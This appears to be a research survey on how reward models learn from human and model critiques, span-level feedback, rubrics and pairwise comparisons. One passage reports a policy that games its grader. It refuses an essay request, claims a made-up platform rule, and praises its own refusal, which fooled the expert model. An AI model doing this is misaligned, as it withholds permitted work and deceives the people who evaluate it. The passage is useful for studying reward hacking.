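To test whether the later rounds of critiques mattered, the researchers used the story grader from each round to train a new policy from scratch. The second- and third-round graders could recover the whole gap, but the first-round grader, which had learned only from the untrained policy's stories, could not. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on stories like the untrained policy's, and the difference appeared only after several hundred training steps. On plans, further rounds often did not bring the grader noticeably closer to the expert.

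Developers would also like to know when to stop without repeatedly asking the expert. If the grader gives an answer the advantage A, and the expert would give it the score R, then a small training step should change the expert's average score by roughly

ΔS ≈ η · E[R · A]

where η is the step size and the average runs over the policy's answers. The expert's score should therefore rise as long as the grader tends to favour the answers that the expert favours. In practice this estimate was too optimistic. Estimates of this kind mostly predicted improvement even while the expert's scores were falling, perhaps because stories could suddenly become incoherent or far too long. Measuring the agreement cleanly also took around 1,000 samples, so the expert's time remains part of the cost of deciding when to stop.

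### Critiques without scores, and scores without critiques

Two further tests on stories examine the value of language more directly. In the first, the researchers put the expert's critique in the grader's prompt as a hint and had the grader write its own assessment. They discarded assessments that mentioned the hint, then fine-tuned the grader to produce the rest without it. This self-distillation recovered about 80% of the gap, whether the hint contained both the critique and the score or only the critique.

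If the result holds for people, experts could write comments without scores, and they wouldn't have to keep a 100-point scale consistent over thousands of stories. However, the critiques may have revealed the scores. The expert wrote each critique first and based the score on it, so a reader could probably guess from the critique whether a story scored 30 or 80.

The second test kept the scores and discarded the critiques. A score from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits of information, while a comparison carries one, and the researchers supplied as many samples as in their largest fine-tuning run, which began with 20,000. The policy still over-optimised this grader within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the grader's agreement with the expert, but the agreement collapsed again within a few hundred steps. The grader trained on full critiques was much more robust, even though its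 rounds lasted 800 steps.

One plausible explanation is that scores and comparisons don't include the reason for a judgment, so the grader may reward long sentences only because the better stories happened to contain them. A critique such as "the sister dies in the second scene and answers the door in the fourth" identifies what lowered the score.

The comparison has a confound, though. The grader trained only on scores gave its score immediately, while the others wrote an assessment first. The extra computation before scoring could have made them harder to exploit, regardless of what they learned from the critiques. Separating the two explanations would require a grader that reasons at length before scoring but was trained only on scores.

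The experiments also simplify human supervision. A language model with a fixed prompt is probably a more consistent expert than a group of novelists would be. Haiku and Opus also come from the same developer, which may have made the expert's judgments on plans easier to learn. The exact percentages deserve little weight because there were only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and runs on identical data varied considerably with the random seed.

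### Whether the reasoning or the extra computation helps

A grader that writes a critique before its verdict is not always more accurate than a scalar one, which outputs only a number. *Think Twice* (2025) finds that critique-writing reward models do not consistently beat scalar ones, and that small reasoning models can score below even weak scalar models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares graders on seven benchmarks. The best scalar model with 8 billion parameters averaged 68.7%, while the paper's own critique-writing grader with 7 billion averaged 63.4% (the paper reports 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists do not average to that). Its 32-billion-parameter version reached 73.0%, slightly above the 71.8% of a scalar model with 70 billion. These models also differ in training data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with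 Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites a more controlled comparison on school mathematics, in which both graders started from the same model. When each picked the best of 16 answers, the grader that wrote text reached about 93.4% and the scalar one 91.0%.

However, accuracy on stored answers is a poor guide to what happens in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closest to supplying the missing control in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b as the expert and trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to predict its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others were trained to imitate the expert's written reasoning before giving a score. A third group also reasoned first, but was trained only on whether its scores matched the expert's.

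At 4 billion parameters, judges trained with and without the expert's reasoning were almost equally accurate, with agreement scores of 85.9 and 85.1 out of 100. But the expert's ratings kept rising only for policies trained against the judge that had imitated the expert's reasoning. Training against the judge that had learned only from scores led to over-optimisation, much as it did with judges that did not reason. Extra computation was therefore not enough to prevent over-optimisation, and something in the expert's reasoning made the judge harder to exploit.

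A rubric could not replace that reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter judge the expert's rubric for each prompt and had it score answers without reasoning first. Its agreement score was 89.7, the highest of any judge mentioned here, but the policies still over-optimised it.

Policies over-optimised more when the expert reasoned less and the judges therefore learned from shorter examples. The judges' reasoning averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens at the three levels of effort. Longer reasoning gives a judge more computation but also contains more of the expert's analysis, so this result does not favour either explanation.

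But the policies that the expert rated highly had learned to deceive it. When asked for an essay on self-improvement, a Llama-3.1-8B policy refused and claimed that the platform's rules forbade essays. It then marked the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a rule to fit the request. This still fooled the expert after the researchers rewrote its prompt to warn against it. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred the same policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time when judging a public creative writing benchmark.

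The judge had apparently learned the expert's blind spots along with its reasoning. The training was a success by the expert's scores, and would also be one by a measure like the performance gap recovered. That measure has the same weakness in the experiments on stories and plans, where a model also made the final judgment of quality.

### Learning from critiques that people wrote

Human critiques can be used to train graders without relying entirely on a model's judgment. HelpSteer3, a public dataset, contains people's comparisons of two answers and their written reasons. The usual way to train a critique-writing grader ignores these reasons and rewards the grader whenever its verdict matches the person's. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the grader can often be right by luck. On the warfarin question, it would receive full reward for preferring answer B even if its only reason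 was that B is shorter.

Graders often reach the correct verdict with a flawed critique. Wang and colleagues found that even Gemini 2.5 Pro did this for 26% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. They also tested whether another model could spot the flaws, using 49 critiques they had labelled themselves. GPT-5 mini judged 49% of these critiques correctly on its own and 86% when it could compare their main arguments with a human critique. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that the human critiques contributed something the model could not easily supply. Adding a reward for similarity to the human critiques raised the average accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter grader from 61.6% to 63.4%.

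Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, found larger gains. They broke each human critique into separate reasons, asked the grader to list its own in order of importance, and had a model match the two lists one to one. The grader's reward is zero if its verdict is wrong. Otherwise it is

(1/H) · Σ P(k)

where H is the number of human reasons, the sum runs over the positions k in the grader's list that hold a match, and P(k) is the fraction of the first k reasons that match. Suppose the person gave two reasons and the grader lists three. If its first and third match, it receives (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. If the matches come second and third, it receives 0.58.

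They compared this reward with one for the verdict alone, keeping the rest of the training the same. This reward raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a 30-billion-parameter model. Both versions wrote reasons before their verdicts, so reasoning first cannot explain the difference.

Training on verdicts alone made the grader's reasons worse. The share of human reasons that the grader found fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its own reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Training with the combined reward instead raised the share of human reasons found to 37%. This improvement carried over only weakly to creative writing judged by different annotators, where the share rose from 23.9% to 25.3%.

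How a method uses human critiques matters a great deal. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran both approaches on 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which had human critiques. With Qwen3-4B, verdict-only training averaged 65.9% over seven benchmarks, and the two critique-based methods averaged 65.9% and 66.3%. With Gemma3-12B, both critique-based methods did slightly worse than verdict-only training. One of them was at a disadvantage because it could use only the 12,000 comparisons with critiques.

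Their own method reached 69.2% and 70.3% on the two models. It trains a helper model to predict which points a good critique of a given pair should cover. A second helper labels each point as covered, missing or wrong in the grader's critique. With m points covered, u missing and e wrong, the critique's score is 2m/(2m + u + 2e), so a wrong point lowers the score more than a missing one. If the grader reaches the wrong verdict in every attempt at a pair, the method shows it the points it missed and has it try again, without revealing the right verdict. The critiques were about as long as those of the other methods, so longer output does not explain the gain.

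Accuracy also rose as Li, Wang and colleagues increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000. However, a much stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned those critiques into lists of points and labelled the examples that trained the second helper. Some of the improvement may come from Qwen3.7-Max's knowledge.

The critique-based grader also trained a better policy. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit, the policy started at 84.8%. Training against the verdict-only grader lowered this to 83.7%, while training against the critique-based grader raised it to 87.1%. The policy could not have gained these points by fooling an LLM judge, but the result is weak evidence about qualities that a program cannot check.

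Human critiques may need work before a grader can learn from them. *MM-RLHF* (2025) trained a critique-writing reward model for systems that handle both images and text. Using annotators' brief notes directly as training targets gave no significant improvement, so the notes had to be expanded into fuller explanations.

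## Feedback on particular passages

A grader trained on critiques may write several sentences of assessment, but the policy usually receives only one number for the whole answer. If one sentence in a 600-word answer is false, that number doesn't show which one. An annotator can identify the sentence with span feedback, which is attached to a marked passage of an answer.

*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) explains that RLHF normally gives its reward only after the last token, which makes it hard to tell which earlier choices helped and which did harm, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

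### One false sentence in five

Suppose the model answers the warfarin question in five sentences, the third of which is false. A checker gives +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, so the answer scores 3. The model's other five-sentence answers average 4, or 0.8 per sentence. An algorithm that uses only the totals gives every sentence an advantage of 3 − 4 = −1, while one that uses the separate scores can compare each score with 0.8.

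| Sentence | Advantage from the total | Advantage from its own score |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen relieves pain and reduces inflammation. | −1 | +0.2 |
| The usual adult dose is 200 to 400 mg. | −1 | +0.2 |
| It is fine to take with warfarin. | −1 | −1.8 |
| It can irritate the stomach. | −1 | +0.2 |
| Most back pain eases within a few weeks. | −1 | +0.2 |

The total is misleading only over a small number of answers. The sentence about the stomach will also appear in answers with no false statement, where its advantage is positive, and over enough answers this cancels out the penalties it gets for errors in other sentences. Sentence scores mainly reduce the number of samples needed for training.

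PPO, unlike GRPO, has a network that predicts reward, so it can partly identify which passages are at fault without anyone marking them. If the predicted reward fell right after the third sentence, PPO would mainly penalize that sentence. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that in practice the advantages of all tokens often share the same sign, especially when the network is inaccurate.

Penalizing only the false sentence can also be a mistake. If the answer had opened with "Both of these drugs are harmless", that opening would have made the false claim more likely. PPO therefore passes part of each reward back to earlier tokens, multiplying the share by a constant factor for each token further back. With a factor of 0.95, a token 20 places before the reward receives 36% of it, and a token 60 places before receives about 5%. Tokens after the reward receive none of it.

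### Separate rewards for separate errors

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, introduced a method called Fine-Grained RLHF. Their model answered questions from Wikipedia passages in its prompt, and crowd workers marked three kinds of error in its answers. A separate reward model learned to detect each kind, at the length of text that suited it:

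- The first judged each part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons, for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence.
- The second judged each sentence for false or unverifiable claims.
- The third scored the whole answer for completeness, since missing information has no location.

The first two gave +1 or −1 at the end of each piece of text. PPO then used a weighted sum of all three rewards.

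The same workers also compared answers in the usual way, and each task took about six minutes per question. When they judged the trained models on 200 test questions, they preferred the fine-grained model's answer 30.5% of the time and the comparison-trained model's 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties. The comparison-trained model made fewer false statements than the starting model but produced more irrelevant and repetitive text.

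This test doesn't isolate the effect of locating errors, because the fine-grained rewards also separated them by kind. An experiment on toxic language isolates it better. A toxicity detector either scored the whole text at the end or measured how much each new sentence changed the score. Those changes add up to the final score, apart from a constant, so the two versions differed mainly in when the reward arrived. Training with the final score reduced GPT-2's average toxicity score, taken from the worst of four samples, from 0.192 to 0.130, while training with the sentence scores reduced it to 0.081. The texts were at most 48 tokens long. The same detector supplied the rewards and measured the results, so some of the gain could be over-optimisation.

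A policy can also exploit rewards given for each sentence. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward model for irrelevance, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens and the policy copied large parts of the passages. Every additional correct sentence earned another positive reward, which probably contributed to this.

### From a critique to token rewards

Annotators often write critiques without marking anything. Text2Grad converts such critiques into rewards for particular tokens. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, describe a procedure with four steps:

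1. GPT-4o reads a prompt and an answer, reasons about the answer's quality and writes a one-paragraph critique. It then quotes the phrases that the critique praises or faults. For summaries, it may quote up to two of each.
2. The developers fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to produce the same kind of critique and quotations. This is the reward model.
3. During training, the reward model comments on each new answer from the policy. A program finds each quotation in the answer and gives its tokens +1 if the phrase was good or −1 if it was poor. All other tokens get 0.
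4. PPO combines these token rewards with the usual penalty, calculates an advantage for each token and updates the policy.

If the critique quotes "fine to take with warfarin" because of the bleeding risk, every token in that phrase gets −1. The policy isn't given the rest of the critique, which has no direct effect on the update, so a dangerous claim gets the same −1 as a clumsy phrase. SDPO instead derives its token-level signal from the model's own predictions when it is given the feedback.

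Some critiques do not apply to any particular phrase in the text. In the paper's example, the critique is that a summary omits a writer's fear of rejection, and the quotations marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". Neither phrase is wrong, but GPT-4o apparently chose them because the missing point could replace them. Training makes these phrases less likely but does not directly make the missing point more likely.

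The table compares Text2Grad with ordinary PPO on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The middle column gives the results when GPT-4o marked phrases without first reasoning and writing a critique. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary matches one written by a person.

| Test | PPO with one reward | Marks without reasoning | Full Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ROUGE-L | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
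| Code, average of four tests | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| AlpacaEval, instruction following | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |
| MT-Bench, conversation, out of 10 | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.58 |

Text2Grad beat PPO on every test here, and again with Mistral-7B. On code, however, training on marks made without reasoning left the model below the 61.1% it scored before this training, so careless localisation can be worse than none. Maniparambil and colleagues found that an explanation helps a self-teacher lower the probability of the wrong continuation. In Text2Grad, an explanation helps earlier, by improving the choice of phrases to mark.

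Text2Grad's lead over PPO is weaker evidence that localising feedback helps, because GPT-4o's judgment may account for part of the gain. Text2Grad learned from GPT-4o's annotations, while PPO's reward model learned from existing preferences or, for code, from test results. A cleaner test would give PPO a single score based on the same GPT-4o critiques.

The summary task also shows that the method is sensitive to how marks become rewards. Labelling about 70% of tokens individually, instead of marking phrases that cover about 30%, reduced ROUGE-L to 0.196, almost exactly the model's starting score. Many of the extra labels fell on function words, which carry little meaning. Keeping the phrases but giving nouns and verbs a larger share of the reward produced a score of 0.237, and concentrating the reward on the start of each phrase produced 0.253. Both scores were worse than ordinary PPO's.

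Human feedback worked almost as well as GPT-4o's on this task, reaching 0.286, and came close on two other automatic measures. This is the best sign that the method could work with people, although it comes from one dataset and relies only on automatic measures.

Wang and colleagues also claim that token rewards are nearly three times as effective for assigning credit early in an answer. This figure comes from a calculation, 0.95⁻²⁰ ≈ 2.8, of how much more weight a reward carries at earlier tokens if it arrives 20 tokens before the end instead of at the end. With a factor of 0.99, which worked best for the single-reward baseline in Fine-Grained RLHF, the ratio is only about 1.2.

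### Rewriting the marked passages

Marks can also guide revisions, which avoids having to choose a reward for each token. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer demanding questions about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Four annotators each read two answers at a time and highlighted what they liked or disliked. They ticked reasons from a list, such as "too wordy" or "misrepresents what the source actually says", and then chose the better answer.

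They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer and only 0.5 liked ones. Some of these marks were imprecise. By the paper's count, the 1,448 highlighted passages contained about 115,000 words, an average of nearly 80 words each, which is closer to a paragraph than a phrase.

The same Llama model then revised each answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time from left to right. An answer with three disliked passages produced four versions, including the original. Each pair of consecutive versions became a training example in which the later version counted as better. The 277 annotated answers yielded 1,303 such pairs.

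Neighbouring versions are nearly identical, which helps to localise the update. The text before an edit has the same probability in both versions, so it cancels out in DPO's loss, and the update depends only on the edit and what follows. But DPO could fail badly on pairs this similar, and CH-Wang and colleagues used a related loss designed for such pairs.

People then compared the models' answers to 40 new prompts. On the Elo scale used in chess, the model trained on stepwise revisions scored 1634, the model trained on plain comparisons of the original answers scored 1465, and the untrained model scored 1383. The 169-point gap between the two trained models means that the first should win about 73% of comparisons with the second. The 95% interval for the gap is 4 to 247 points, or 51% to 81% of comparisons, so the size of the gain is quite uncertain.

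Marking passages and comparing two answers took annotators 455 seconds, while comparing alone took 419 seconds. The small difference makes sense because they must read both long answers carefully either way.

Most of the gain seems to come from having revised answers that address the feedback. The number of pairs and the small steps between versions explain little of it. With only 277 stepwise pairs, the rating was still 1620. Pairing each original answer with its final revision, skipping the versions in between, gave 1612. These differences are well within the noise.

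The experiment shows that feedback plus revision can beat comparisons, though it took about 9% more of the annotators' time. It leaves open whether the annotators needed to mark anything, because it had no group that commented on the whole answer and none in which the model revised without human feedback.

### What an unmarked passage means

All four annotators reviewed the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which answer to choose, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement on exact passages and reasons was negligible.

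CH-Wang and colleagues reply that an annotator who leaves a passage unmarked does not necessarily disagree with one who marks it. They never asked the annotators to find every fault, so one might mark a vague opening and another a misquoted source, and each might accept the other's mark if asked. This is plausible, especially for dislikes, but they did not test it. They could have shown each annotator the others' marks along with some randomly chosen passages and compared how often the annotators accepted each.

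The human review of Text2Grad's marks comes close to such a test. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general questions, GPT-4o had marked as poor only 46% of the tokens that the reward model did. Yet people with relevant expertise judged the reward model's marks correct in 82% of cases. So most of the marks in one set can look reasonable even when another set differs a great deal. But the reviewers also read the critique that justified each mark, which may have persuaded them.

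Agreement also depends on the unit of text being judged. The crowd workers in Fine-Grained RLHF rarely agreed on exact boundaries, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether a part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. Chance alone would give about 50%, because they marked almost half of these parts. They agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore trained their reward models on sentences and parts of sentences instead of exact marks. The workers had passed a qualification task that admitted 15 of about 70 applicants.

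The methods differ in how they treat unmarked text. Fine-Grained RLHF trains its reward models to classify it as free of errors, which makes sense only because the workers had to mark every error they found. If the workers overlooked half of the false sentences, the reward model would learn to reward similar statements. Text2Grad gives unmarked text a reward of zero, and the revision method mostly leaves it unchanged, so both can work even if annotators mark only what bothers them most.

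### When marks point to the wrong place

The reply about unmarked passages doesn't help if the marks themselves are wrong. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 crowd workers to check short promotional summaries of hotels against the hotels' descriptions and mark anything incorrect, misleading or impossible to verify. Company experts then reviewed 60 of the marks, 20 of each type, and found no error in 32.

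The workers were native English speakers with good approval records, and they could earn a bonus for passing two attention checks, but only 24% passed. Each worker annotated eight summaries. This gives exactly two annotations for each of the 496 summaries, so the data must include the workers who failed. Marks from those who passed may have been better, but the study does not report their error rate separately. It also tested only evaluation and did not train a model on the marks.

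Even a fairly careful annotator can produce this many false alarms when most of the text is correct. Suppose a worker judges 80% of sentences correctly, and one sentence in five is false. In every five sentences, the worker marks an average of 0.8 false sentences and 0.8 true ones, so half of the marks are wrong. The marks are still informative, because the worker marks 80% of false sentences but only 20% of true ones. If the mistakes are random, training will still penalize false sentences more than true ones on average, and models of annotator error can correct for some of the remaining noise.

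Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. The problem was worse with longer hotel descriptions, and Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a detail as an error when they could not quickly find it in the description. A policy trained on such marks could learn to leave out accurate details that are hard to look up. A comparison between two summaries might have the same bias, but span feedback would directly penalize the accurate detail.

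Replacing the workers with a language model did not solve the problem. GPT-4o marked 258 errors in the summaries with longer descriptions and 298 in those with shorter ones, while each group of workers marked 144 to 176. GPT-4o's reasons were often nonsensical, whereas o3-mini made few marks but accurate ones. Asking the models to be more lenient, with an example of a correct summary, led them to mark even more errors. Text2Grad also relied on GPT-4o, but it limited the number of quotations in summaries and required an argument before each mark. Those constraints may explain why people accepted 82% to 94% of its reward models' marks.

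## Ratings on several criteria compared with one overall judgment

Span feedback separates an answer's faults by where they occur. Annotators can also separate them by kind, for example by rating accuracy and brevity on separate scales. Training usually needs a single number for each answer, though, so someone must decide how much each rating counts. An annotator who compares two whole answers weighs the criteria without having to state how much each one counts.

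### Three ways to collect a judgment

Overall comparisons become a reward through the Bradley-Terry formula, as in the standard method.

Attribute ratings use the same few scales for every prompt. Annotators for Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Developers can train a reward model to predict these ratings, then use one prediction or a weighted sum of them as the reward. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. A model trained on all five attributes scored 92.4%, and one trained on comparisons, with strong preferences weighted more than slight ones, scored 92.7%. Training first on helpfulness ratings and then on comparisons gave 93.7%, so the two kinds of feedback probably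 contain somewhat different information.

A rubric lists criteria for one particular prompt. An LLM judge checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, call this explicit aggregation. They also tried implicit aggregation, where the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. In that case the judge weighs the criteria itself, and nobody can see the weights it used.

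### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose two answers to the warfarin question both warn about bleeding. Answer C is long and thorough, and answer D is short and opens with the warning. A hospital pharmacist wants patients to recognise a bleed, while a writer of patient leaflets knows that many readers stop after a few lines, so they give different weights to the same five criteria.

| Criterion | Answer C | Answer D | Pharmacist's weight | Leaflet writer's weight |
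|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about serious bleeding | Yes | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Names a safer painkiller | Yes | No | 3 | 2 |
| Lists the signs of a bleed | Yes | No | 3 | 1 |
| Opens with the warning | No | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| Stays under 100 words | No | Yes | 1 | 2 |

With the pharmacist's weights, C scores 11/14, or 0.79, and D scores 8/14, or 0.57. The leaflet writer's weights swap the two scores. Both experts consider the warning most important, but its weight can't affect the ranking because both answers include the warning. The ranking depends only on whether the two criteria that C alone meets outweigh the two that D alone meets.

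GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a narrow margin has the same effect as a wide one in a group of four answers like C and four like D. The higher-scoring kind gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, even if their scores are only 0.01 apart.

Weights matter less when better answers tend to score higher on most criteria. Gunjal and colleagues labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A policy trained without these labels scored 38.8% on a set of medical questions, compared with 37.2% for a policy trained with them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so removing criteria did more harm than removing the labels.

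### What separate criteria reveal and miss

Separate criteria make a judgment easier to inspect. If answer C loses, the developers can see that it was too long, and they can try other weights without having anyone reread the answer. Experts can write a rubric once and have a model apply it to thousands of answers. The rubric also helps the model judge more accurately. Gunjal and colleagues asked model judges to score a doctor-approved answer and a deliberately worsened copy. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often with a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most.

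The objections come largely from research on grading students' work, which Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) review in *JudgmentBench*. One is the halo effect, where a reader's overall impression influences their ratings on individual criteria. A patient who finds answer A kind may also rate it highly for accuracy, so five ratings may contain little more information than one. The halo effect could explain why four extra attributes did not help on RewardBench, but another possible explanation is that RewardBench tests only overall preference.

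Experts also recognise qualities that they find hard to describe in advance, such as the persuasive force of a legal brief. A rubric can miss a fault that nobody foresaw. An answer could meet all five criteria in the table, and so score 1.0, but also tell the man to stop taking his warfarin until his back recovers, which could give him a stroke. A pharmacist comparing two whole answers would probably notice the dangerous advice.

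### Lawyers using both methods

In May 2026, researchers from Stanford, the data company Snorkel AI and the legal software company Harvey released JudgmentBench, which tests both methods with lawyers. It contains 30 tasks typical of large American law firms, such as revising an indemnification clause or drafting questions for prospective jurors. Legal experts had already written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. Responses earned points for required content and lost them for faults such as invented facts.

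To compare the two methods, the researchers needed a standard of quality independent of both. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write each document at three levels, telling it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. It wrote 50 versions for each task and level. The researchers kept the differences between levels small so that comparisons would not be trivial, and a lawyer with over 30 years' experience considered those differences realistic.

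The 51 lawyers who annotated the documents had a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven lawyers from two large firms volunteered through their firms' pro bono programmes, and Snorkel AI recruited the rest. On each task, a lawyer saw one document from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared all three pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task, producing 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

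| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgments | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of individual judgments in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

For the individual measure, a rubric judgment means two scores by the same lawyer, with ties counted as half right.

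The gap looks much larger in the first row partly because the scales differ. Guessing gives a correlation of 0 but a success rate of 50%. If the success rates are rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect record gives 1, they become 0.34 and 0.08. The gap between them is then about 0.25, still smaller than the gap of 0.76 between the correlations.

Pooling accounts for most of the remaining difference. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on a task. If each is right 66.9% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right about 93% of the time. The actual pooled comparisons put 91% of the pairs in the intended order. For rubrics, at 54.2% accuracy, the same calculation gives 64%, and the actual pooled scores got 57% right. More lawyers might not help the rubrics much, because everyone uses the same criteria, and if those miss what separates the levels, averaging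 more scores won't correct the error.

The individual figure is more useful to someone who wants a single lawyer to choose between two drafts. The pooled figure may be more relevant to training a reward model, which learns from many judgments, but only if the annotators' mistakes cancel out, and mistakes that come from a preference most annotators share do not.

### The effect of length

The lawyers may have shared a preference for longer documents. The document intended to be better was longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so a person who always chose the longer one would have matched the intended order almost every time.

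Yang and colleagues tested this by having Claude rewrite the weaker documents to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve lawyers returned to judge 300 pairs in which the excellent document had not changed. Their preference for it fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helps the longer document equally in both cases and nothing else changes, the two results separate into two parts:

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L and 0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

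This gives L = 0.133 for length and Q = 0.070 for everything else, so about two thirds of the lawyers' original advantage over guessing was associated with length. The share unrelated to length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

With length balanced, the model predicts a success rate of 57.0%, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. This does not show that the methods are nearly equal, because the two figures come from different samples and length may have affected the rubric scores too. Some of the extra length may also have been useful, since a careful legal analysis covers more exceptions and Claude may have improved a weak document by expanding it. But the main result is much weaker evidence for comparisons than 0.908 against 0.150 suggests.

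The rubrics also had weaknesses. Two documents from different levels received the same number of points on a single content criterion about three quarters of the time. When the points differed, the nominally better document scored higher only slightly more than half the time. Deductions for faults did not explain the lawyers' poor results with rubrics, but they did affect GPT-5.4's results. GPT-5.4 gave the excellent documents more points for content but also deducted more for faults. If those faults were real, the intended order may have been wrong in some cases.

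It is also unclear whether comparisons captured expertise that the rubrics missed. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the intended document 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those with three years or less. The groups had only seven and three members, so the difference may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that comparing two documents may be easier than scoring one against a list.

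The results apply more to these rubrics and documents than to rubrics in general. One model wrote every document, and it was instructed to raise or lower all six qualities together, whereas a real brief may be thorough but unclear. The experts had also fixed the rubrics before anyone chose the three levels of quality. In a follow-up with mixed qualities, GPT-5.4 still did better with comparisons, at 58% against 45%, but no lawyers took part. The researchers did not train a model on either kind of judgment.

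### When ratings and comparisons conflict

The form of the question can change which answer wins, even without a rubric. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for individual answers and, separately, comparisons of the same answers. They checked whether the higher-rated answer also won the comparison. For 500 pairs judged by people, the two methods disagreed 59% of the time.

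Most of these disagreements were mild. In 45% of all pairs, one method produced a tie and the other produced a winner. The methods produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs, but that is about a third of the 41.5% in which both produced a winner. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed a similar pattern over 42,000 pairs.

Some of the conflict may also come from differences between annotators. In comparisons, a fourth annotator agreed with the combined verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie. But Bansal and colleagues also found cases where annotators focused on different qualities depending on the method. In one, those comparing answers preferred one for its dense detail, while those rating it on its own marked it down for being dense and not following the instructions.

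In one study, each kind of feedback looked better when the evaluation used the same kind. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to choose the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the answers chosen by the ratings-trained model won 39.2% of the time and those chosen by the comparison-trained model won 45.1%. Without selection, answers won 33.9% of the time. When people instead rated each answer separately, selection with the ratings-trained model produced a slightly larger gain, about 5 points compared with 4.

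### Training on rubrics and checklists

The same problem affects some of the best results for rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical questions. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini scored the policy's answers. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a policy trained on the judge's overall scores from 1 to 10.

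In another experiment, they trained on HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others from the same set. The results show where the gain came from.

| Information given to the judge | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference | 35.9% |

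A reference answer alone produced about two thirds of the gain from 23.9% to 35.9%. Turning it into a rubric added the remaining 4.2 points, and these rubrics worked about as well as those written by doctors. All three rubric versions used implicit aggregation, so the most successful method was a single overall judgment made with a list of criteria at hand. Implicit aggregation generally did better than adding up the criteria with fixed weights.

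GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the test, so the policy could have scored higher by exploiting the grader's mistakes. Rubric training also raised accuracy by up to 7% in relative terms on a multiple-choice science test, where the policy could not do this. But the experiment did not compare rubrics with human preferences as a source of reward.

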